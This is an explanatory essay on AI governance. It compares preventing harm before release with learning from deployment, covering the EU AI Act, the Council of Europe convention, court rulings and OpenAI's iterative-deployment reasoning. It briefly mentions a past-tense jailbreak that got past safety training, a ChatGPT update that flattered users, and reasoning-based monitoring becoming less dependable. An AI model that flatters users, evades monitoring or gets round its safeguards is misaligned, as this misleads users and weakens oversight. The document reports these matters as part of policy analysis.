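# Preventing harm in advance and learning from deployment in general-purpose AI

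## What do the two approaches disagree about?

Two broad approaches aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people. In the first, prevention before use, a system may go into use only after someone has ruled out its serious harms or reduced them to a level the law accepts. In the second, learning by deployment, the provider (the company or body that develops a system and makes it available) releases the system partly to find out what harms it causes, and then corrects it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its form of this "iterative deployment". The two approaches conflict most often over systems that can do many things, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with them.

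Suppose a provider's new chatbot model has passed its tests, refusing when testers asked for help with fraud and with weapons. Within a few months, a hundred million people may be using it. ChatGPT grew that quickly: OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The provider does not know what the new model's users will ask for or what they will do with the answers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), laboratory evaluations still give a poor practical picture of what AI systems can do in the world and what risks they carry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting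 harmful requests in the past tense.

A provider can hold a model back until it knows more, or release it and watch what happens. But much of what the provider needs to know comes only from users.

### A product without an intended purpose

General-purpose AI is a model, or a system built on one, that can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. For example, the same model can draft a contract, comfort a teenager and debug a payroll program.

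This is awkward for product-safety law, which starts from what a product is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Someone assessing a program for reading mammograms therefore knows to ask which patients and scanners it will be used with and how many tumours it misses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The evaluator keeps back some of the data, for which the right answers are known, and counts the program's errors on it. The test has an obvious target, it covers a bounded set of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. It can still mislead, even when everyone knows what the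 model is supposed to do. Gstrein and colleagues describe a model that detected brain tumours well on one medical centre's scans and much worse on another's.

A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words, and this training doesn't give it a particular purpose. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, but Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks tenuous. The Act's wider notion of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is of limited help because it means use that departs from the intended purpose, so the system must already have one. Because general-purpose AI lacks a particular purpose, Gstrein and colleagues also find it hard to fit into the Act's risk classes, which sort systems by application.

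One option is to regulate what people do with a model instead of the model itself. Wang and colleagues recommend rules aimed at uses and impacts. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank more hostile to precaution, also prefers case-based rules for specific applications to one general regime (AEI, 2024). Such rules work well for a bank that uses a chatbot to screen loan applicants. They work less well for the hundred million people at home, because the Act defines a "deployer" as the party that uses a system under its own authority and excludes personal, non-professional use. When these people use the provider's own chatbot, a safety rule has to bind the provider, whether at release or afterwards.

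### Precaution and rights

People who want harm prevented before use often appeal to the precautionary principle, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Governments agreed on a weak form in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a state may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction but little else, since a government can accept the principle and still decide that a given measure costs too much.

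The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. A statement printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) takes this position. It came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists that the network convened in January 1998, and it also calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. The organisers explained that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". In the case of the provider above, the weak form would stop a regulator from waiting for proof of harm before acting, whereas the strong form would prevent release until the provider had made a case for safety.

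Nobody can prove that a chatbot is harmless in every conversation, and critics raise the same objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in general. The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, reports the complaint that precaution ignores the losses from forgone progress, along with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning of a "paralysing effect". Holding back a useful product can also hurt people, so a rule that demanded proof of harmlessness from every course of action, including inaction, would permit none of them. The Wingspread group did ask for an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but this only partly answers the objection. In practice, most users of the principle take a position somewhere in between. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, recount the conditions that the European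 Commission attached to it in 2000. The principle applies only after a scientific evaluation leaves real grounds for concern, so intuition is not enough. The measures must then be proportionate, be consistent with earlier ones, take account of the costs of action and inaction, and be open to revision as evidence comes in.

A rights-based duty differs from precaution, though the two often appear together. Precaution is a response to uncertainty about harm, while a right limits what others may do to a person even when they know exactly what will happen and the total benefit is positive. Suppose ten million people enjoy an image generator, and a few thousand of them use it to make sexual pictures of women who never agreed to it. There is no scientific uncertainty here, so precaution does not apply. Someone adding up harms and benefits might allow the product. Someone who starts from what each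 of those women is owed would allow it only with safeguards, if at all, and would not weigh the other users' enjoyment against her claim.

Vargas and De Gregorio argue that European digital law has moved towards this second way of thinking. Its drafters measure risk against fundamental rights rather than formally invoking precaution, partly because the laboratory methods that work for pesticides can't assess harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Vargas and De Gregorio do see traces of precaution in the AI Act's list of banned practices. Some campaigners think even this approach concedes too much. Access Now, a digital-rights group, objects that a risk-based law lets companies weigh their own operations against people's rights, which it calls "non-negotiable".

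Courts and legislators do weigh rights against each other. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's legislators banned certain systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. They acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which are also rights, and defended it as proportionate. However, a rights-based instrument (a treaty, law or standard that starts from what people are owed) rules out the reasoning that a large enough gain to many makes up for any wrong done to a few.

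Human rights and precaution can also work in sequence. In *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), ECNL, a European civil-society law centre, proposes banning or suspending uses whose consequences are inherently incompatible with human rights and requiring assessment of the rest before deployment. As a precaution, an assessor who is unsure how risky a system is would have to choose the higher rating.

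### Acting before harm and acting after it

Preventive rules apply before anyone is hurt. They include licences, impact assessments, and the AI Act's "conformity assessment", in which a provider demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. Other rules apply afterwards, including compensation, fines, recalls and duties to report accidents. These can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. That incentive works only if victims can show who caused the damage, and the Wingspread participants complained that victims often cannot. Showing this is harder with general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it remains unclear how well existing liability law works in such cases.

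Whoever decides on a release can go wrong in two ways: by blocking something safe or by releasing something harmful. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let *p* be the chance that the model is harmful, *L* the loss if it is harmful and goes out anyway, and *B* the benefit people forgo if it is safe and stays in. Release has the lower expected loss when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, when *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

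If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, release makes sense only when the chance of harm is below one in a hundred, and if loss and benefit are equal, the chance only has to be below one half. Cautious and permissive people can both accept this formula, and I suspect many of them do without writing it down.

The two approaches disagree about what goes into the comparison. Nobody knows *p* for a new general-purpose model. Advocates of learning from deployment add that releasing the model is one way to find out. Someone who starts from rights objects to the comparison itself, because *L* and *B* may fall on different people.

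Lawmakers can make the same two errors. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, recall that authorities in the first years of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want lawmakers to pass rules they expect to revise rather than wait, since waiting also shapes what happens, but they admit that institutions tend to avoid changing rules that were hard to pass.

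The disagreement reflects an older problem. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a technology is easiest to change when least is known about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have built their work around the technology, and some of them will fight to keep it as it is. ChatGPT went from launch to mass use in about two months, which left very little time to learn about its effects before it became hard to change.

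Collingridge also proposed remedies. One is to keep other options open so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. Genus and Stirling think recent writers on responsible innovation undervalue this remedy. The better-known one is to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and are easy to reverse. Both camps can cite this advice, because it seems to support releasing a system and correcting it later, but only when the release meets those conditions.

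The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds it less severe where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and where engineers can build in layers of protection at a limited number of well-run sites, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. Control has been less successful where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, and both conditions appear to apply to general-purpose AI.

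### Proof, cost and reversal

Once the definitions are settled, supporters of the two approaches still disagree about who must prove what, who bears the harm caused by learning from deployment, and whether mistakes can be undone.

The two approaches disagree about who has the burden of proof. Prevention before use requires the provider to show that the model is safe enough, while learning from deployment allows the release unless someone can show a sufficient danger. Both are hard to show. A provider's testers may find nothing wrong, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this does not mean the risk is low, because such tests often miss flaws. Outside critics are in a worse position, since the developer holds the training data and internal test results and often discloses neither. This seems a good practical reason to require the provider at least to produce evidence, whether or not one accepts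 the strong precautionary principle.

Some of the people harmed while providers learn from deployment never chose to take part. The European Commission's text of the AI Act addresses this problem in formal trials by defining the informed consent given by "subjects" of real-world testing. But a woman whose photograph a stranger puts into an image generator has given no consent. Under Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution, which suggests that AI providers should pay for the harm their releases cause. However, money cannot make up for every harm, and delaying a release can also hurt people, such as patients whom a better diagnostic tool would have helped.

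Whether a mistake can be undone depends on both how the model was released and what harm it caused. A provider can change or switch off a model overnight if it runs on the provider's own servers, though other businesses may by then depend on it. The provider cannot recall a model released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Even when a provider can correct the model, it cannot reverse the spread of an intimate image or the death of someone who followed dangerous advice. The case for learning from deployment is strongest when both the release and the harm are reversible, and weakest when neither is.

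Few laws or companies follow either approach strictly. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI starts from human rights, and the EU AI Act combines checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. Companies that favour early release also test their models first. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards, although they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their decision fits neither the strong precautionary principle nor an approach that relies only on learning from use.

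The EU's 2026 ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images also combines both approaches. It covers systems intended to make such images, and other systems if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must prevent the abuse and, where necessary, correct it once someone observes or reports it. The duty to correct depends on what is reasonable for the system, including how the provider released it, so a company with a web interface may have to follow up reports of misuse that the publisher of an open-source model would never receive.

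## What must be prevented before use under rights-based law?

The EU's ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images is stricter than most rights-based law on AI. In Europe, that law rests mainly on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act. Both provide for banning some uses. For all other uses, someone must assess the risk beforehand and reduce it, with considerable discretion over how much reduction is enough.

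### A treaty that starts from human rights

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. It opened a treaty for signature in Vilnius that covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty is meant to make activities over that life "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It creates no new human rights. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing obligations to AI, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). That report is a guide to the text, not an authoritative interpretation.

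Article 1 qualifies "fully consistent" by having states adjust their measures to the severity and probability of the harm. The treaty binds states, which must apply it to their own authorities and to companies working on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, including those that sell chatbots to the public, Article 3 requires states only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

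Each state must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, acknowledging the risks is not enough, but new legislation isn't always necessary and voluntary measures can count. So a government might try to meet the obligation through an agreement with industry. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, whereas Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures.

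In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a law scholar at Lund University, compares the published drafts with the final text and concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. The drafting group met in confidence, and the official documents do not show which states wanted what. An earlier committee had set out the advantages of a loose "framework" treaty: detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova does not think the treaty is necessarily weak. It has no list of high-risk systems like the EU's, but it ties every obligation to human rights law, so a state can't satisfy it just by leaving a system off a list.

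Article 16 of the treaty requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Testing before first use, and again after a significant modification, is required only "where appropriate". The measures must also take account of a system's "context and intended use", which is hard to do for general-purpose AI. The explanatory report adds that assessors may consider projected benefits to society, along with how long a harm would last and whether it could be reversed, so they can weigh benefits against risks to some extent even under a rights treaty.

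Article 16 also requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself prohibits no system or use. Each state decides what is incompatible and whether a milder measure would be enough. The drafters thought that a state should consider a ban only where it finds the risk unacceptable, and should keep any ban under review so that it can lift it once there are adequate safeguards.

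The treaty also allows some learning from use. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments in which developers can experiment with AI under an authority's supervision. The explanatory report gives the example of regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials, limited in time and scale) and accepts "live experimentation" under the authorities' direct supervision. The drafters reason, as supporters of early release do, that realistic trials may uncover problems that isolated testing does not. But these arrangements must avoid adverse impacts on human rights, so the treaty does not support a company that releases a model to everyone and waits for complaints.

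The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to the protection of their national security interests. It also generally exempts research and development on systems not yet made available, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company can therefore train and test a new model in-house largely outside the treaty, though the drafters expected the design of any system that later reaches users to comply in principle.

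The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs ratification by three member states and one more signatory of any kind. If the last of them ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027. A Council of Europe leaflet can give the wrong impression by describing "a global framework in place", although it lists the same single ratification.

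When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies through the AI Act. So for now, the Act is the place to find what the convention requires of a chatbot's provider.

### What the EU AI Act requires before use

Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain practices regardless of safeguards. For example, it bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

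These prohibitions have limits. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Police may use live face recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or averting a terrorist attack. Most of the prohibitions also concern a particular use, so a general-purpose model can lawfully be on the market even though an employer could use it illegally to judge from a video call which workers seem resentful.

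The Act sets a longer procedure for "high-risk" systems, which are those used in sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need. The provider must be able to judge the remaining, or "residual", risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

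The Act does not give a figure for "acceptable". Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 9% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men, and after retraining the figures are 7% and 6%. The gap has shrunk by two thirds, but the remaining percentage point could still deny hundreds of women an interview if enough employers use the software. An engineer may be satisfied with this result, but a lawyer who starts from the right to equal treatment may still consider it discrimination. In most of the listed fields, including employment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree with its judgement before the product goes on sale.

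Technical standards were supposed to make the judgement less personal. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. They missed an April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, but it covers a provider's quality management, and the others are still in development.

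Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a task for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and not for the provider. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

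An organization that completes an Article 27 assessment must notify a supervisory authority of the results. The assessment suits a welfare office that wants to rank benefit claims, because the office knows who its claimants are and what happens to them if the ranking is wrong. But the duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with hiring software doesn't have to do the assessment, and nobody has to do one for people who use a chatbot at home. Article 27 also doesn't bar the use of a system after a bad result.

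General-purpose AI can become high-risk when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. This puts responsibility on the party that chose the use, though a small firm may not realize that writing a prompt can bring these duties.

### Before the release of the most capable models

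The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because its high-risk rules depend on a specific use. The strictest of these separate rules apply to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it as a hostile user would, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.

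The article says little about how to do this. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which companies may choose to sign. A signatory draws up a framework in advance that defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model would be capable of, and states which tiers it regards as acceptable. For each model it then works through a sequence:

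1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people on a large scale; and loss of human control over the model. The signatory must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
2. It analyses each risk, using evaluations of the model alongside other evidence.
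3. It compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict, postpone or withdraw the model.
5. It sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

This is the closest the EU comes to prevention before use for general-purpose AI. Before the public gets access to a model, a company that follows the Code must write down its reason for releasing it. But the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. The AI Office receives a report, but the company does not have to wait for a licence. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Code also lacks the legal force of a harmonised standard, so signing it creates no presumption that a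 provider has complied. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

The four compulsory risks are mostly catastrophes. A model that gives worse medical advice in Romanian than in English, or produces fake pictures that make one woman's life miserable, is unlikely to meet the threshold for an EU-wide systemic risk. Someone who starts from individual rights may find this odd, since harm to a single person can violate that person's rights.

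### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The dates are now as follows.

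| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models (including Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | unchanged; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields (including Articles 9 and 27) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
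| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of early December 2026, the prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the requirement of acceptable residual risk and the fundamental rights impact assessment will not apply for another year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, also mentions a grace period for older systems. In general, a high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. This gives a provider with a doubtful product a reason to launch it in November 2027 rather than in January 2028, which undermines the rules' preventive purpose.

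The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. That is fair, because a company can't easily show it has met a requirement whose technical content nobody has written. But people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without the protection. In May, the EU had also told the other signatories of the Framework Convention that it would meet its obligations through the AI Act, and in July it postponed a large part of that Act.

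The changes also failed to satisfy critics who think the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### How much risk the courts tolerate

Words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. European judges have ruled on similar questions about older dangers, and their decisions give some idea of how strict a preventive duty can be. Stoyanova expects the new convention and human rights case law to influence each other, since the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties.

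That court's best-known statement of the duty to prevent harm comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher in London became fixated on a pupil. There were warning signs, including vandalism at the family's home, and the police knew of several. In 1988 the teacher shot the boy, who survived, and killed his father. The court held that a state can violate the right to life by failing to protect someone from another private person, but only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified individual and failed to take reasonable steps that might have averted it. The judges added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. They found no violation of the right to life in this case, because there was no decisive moment when the police could have been expected to see that the family's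 lives were in such danger.

This standard is hard for the victim to meet. It also fits general-purpose AI poorly before release, since nobody can yet identify which of a hundred million users is in danger.

*Tătar v Romania* (2009) is closer to the problem of a risky technology. A father and son lived near a mine in Baia Mare that used cyanide to extract gold. In January 2000 a dam there failed, and about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped. The father and son could not prove that the cyanide had worsened the son's asthma, but the court still found that Romania had violated their right to respect for private and family life and the home. It did so because the authorities had not properly assessed the mine's risks in advance or taken adequate measures to protect people living nearby, and had let the mine keep operating after the accident. The judges referred to the precautionary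 principle in its weak form.

The EU's own courts have dealt with the opposite complaint, that a government has been too cautious. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people, but the EU's scientific advisers had not concluded that there was an immediate danger. The manufacturer sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that authorities cannot base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. They also cannot demand zero risk, because no one can prove that a product carries none. They may act before the danger is certain, provided that they first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

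If a new chatbot might encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, a regulator that refused to allow it until its provider had ruled out every such conversation would be asking for zero risk. But if earlier chatbots had already encouraged several users to harm themselves, the risk would no longer be hypothetical, and a state that had never assessed it would be in a weak position under the reasoning in *Tătar*. Once the regulator received reports that a particular user was in danger, even the narrow *Osman* test might apply. The duty to prevent harm therefore becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and much of the evidence about general-purpose AI comes from people using it.

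### Do these duties preclude harm?

Only the outright prohibitions in these instruments come close to ruling out harm in advance, although the instruments sometimes have a reputation for doing so more broadly, and companies complain about them on that basis. A company may not sell a prohibited system even with a warning label or a promise to monitor it, though a ban still depends on enforcement. Everywhere else, the law accepts that some people will be hurt. The Framework Convention requires states to mitigate risks, and the AI Act allows residual risk that is judged acceptable. Both provide for monitoring and remedies after release, which would be pointless if the duties before release removed all danger.

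A more serious criticism is that the assessment may not measure the risk properly. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025), an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, writes that this works if the assessor can foresee the harms and put rough probabilities on them. An assessor can count a lift's past failures, but has to guess how millions of people will use a general-purpose model and what other software it will be connected to. Khutsishvili argues that the usual methods cannot account for this and may give regulators false confidence.

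Khutsishvili also argues that the Act treats "systemic risk" largely as a technical property of the model, which increases with the model's capabilities and reach. But whether anyone gets hurt also depends on where people use the model and who supervises them. If the law defines the danger as a property of the model, companies will respond with technical compliance measures and neglect these other factors. Khutsishvili would prefer provisional categories, regularly revised by monitoring bodies from several disciplines. The EU revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus a little over two years after passing it, but new deadlines and extra bans do not help anyone assess a model that has no fixed use.

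The objection seems right about the numbers. A provider's statement that the risk of large-scale manipulation is acceptable should not be read like a failure rate for brakes. But the objection is weaker as an argument for abolishing the assessment, because the assessment has uses that do not depend on its accuracy.

One purpose of a written assessment before release is to make somebody responsible. A provider that has signed a statement that its safeguards are adequate can't later suggest that safety was up to the users or the company that built the app. Another purpose is to create a record. Suppose a chatbot's provider writes in March that its model might encourage self-harm in long conversations, tests only short ones, and releases it in April. If a teenager dies in September, the March document will show the family's lawyer what the company knew and when. If the document doesn't mention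 self-harm, the lawyer can ask whether a competent assessor would have thought of it. *Osman* also depended on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, and the family lost because they could not show enough.

A record may also change what happens before release. An employee who must sign an assessment may insist on another week of testing. This effect is plausible, but it depends on whether anyone will read the document critically. A provider that expects no questions can fill in the template with reassuring sentences, creating the false confidence that critics fear. The Code of Practice partly guards against this by normally requiring signatories to bring in independent evaluators as well as test the model themselves. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also mentions giving independent auditors access to a system.

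The record is also of little use to injured people who cannot see it. Article 14 of the Framework Convention would require states to ensure that people affected by an AI system get enough information to contest a decision that relied on it and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. But the Code's model reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish at most a summary, from which they may remove commercially sensitive material. The family in the example would therefore probably have to go to court to get the March document.

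## Why do some argue that releasing AI makes it safer?

Before release, developers can assess only the harms that somebody has thought of. OpenAI argues that it discovers many others by letting people use its models, and that what it learns makes the next model safer. On this view, a company that waits until it is certain its models are safe before releasing them may never discover some of the harms it needs to prevent.

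### OpenAI's reasoning

The fullest account is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. In it, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly, when systems that solved toy problems gave way to one that changed the world. In that case, OpenAI could learn little from weak systems about the one that mattered, except by using them to rehearse. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, today's model is similar enough to the next one that OpenAI can learn how to make the next one safer by watching people use and misuse this one.

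OpenAI also doubts that theory can predict every danger, so it tests models before release and keeps measuring afterwards.

Supporters also argue that if AI improves in public a little at a time, schools, employers and legislators can get used to each version before a stronger one arrives. This could help even if OpenAI learned nothing from the releases. For example, a teacher who has marked a few essays written by a chatbot can change the next assignment.

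The reasoning predates today's AI, and Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces it to several twentieth-century thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred small social experiments to revolutions because reformers could learn from their errors. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that planners know too little to do better than "muddle through" in limited steps. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about technical risk, argued that trying to anticipate and prevent risks often weakens a society's ability to cope with surprises. If Wildavsky is right, strict prevention can leave people less safe even when it averts the dangers regulators expected.

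### Four premises

For OpenAI's argument to work, four things have to be true:

- Each new model is only a small step beyond the last.
- Somebody can see the harm it does.
- The provider can undo the harm, or at least stop it from growing.
- The provider acts on what it sees.

Critics have mostly questioned the assumption that each release is a small step. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance institute at Oxford, who said that learning from deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several past releases that felt like jumps. Mowshowitz worries most about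 a future jump when existing safeguards stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

OpenAI partly concedes the point, since it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, and adds that large training runs are essentially experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

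OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Faster improvement leaves less time at each level of ability for the company to study what happened and for schools and legislatures to adapt. It does not prove that the steps between releases have grown, because a company can also release more often.

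Harm is easiest to see when a model runs on the provider's own servers, where staff can check what people ask for. Even there, it may be getting harder to see. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning its models write before they act, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable with the newest models.

A release can also become irreversible sooner than the provider planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the model's parameters later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked after 12 days. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a provider can responsibly take far more risks with a model it hosts than with one that anyone can download.

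OpenAI has also acted on what it observed. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cites the company's 2026 pause of an internal model as support for iterative deployment. The 2025 statement also allows that a model's risks may at some point outweigh its benefits, in which case OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Mowshowitz considers this essential, and supports releasing models in steps only if the company uses the experience partly to decide when to stop.

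### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in stages with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before becoming incoherent. In February 2019 it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it used the time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

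Six months into GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI planned to release the largest version soon, but warned that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-2 may have been harmless, the caution may have worked, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

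OpenAI learned more from GPT-3, a much stronger model. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 as a service, so outside developers could build products on it while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years. Its first author, Miles Brundage, later headed the company's policy research.

OpenAI's staff had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which someone spreads misleading political text on a large scale. But the hundreds of people or groups they stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were using the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen such uses or not expected them to be so common.

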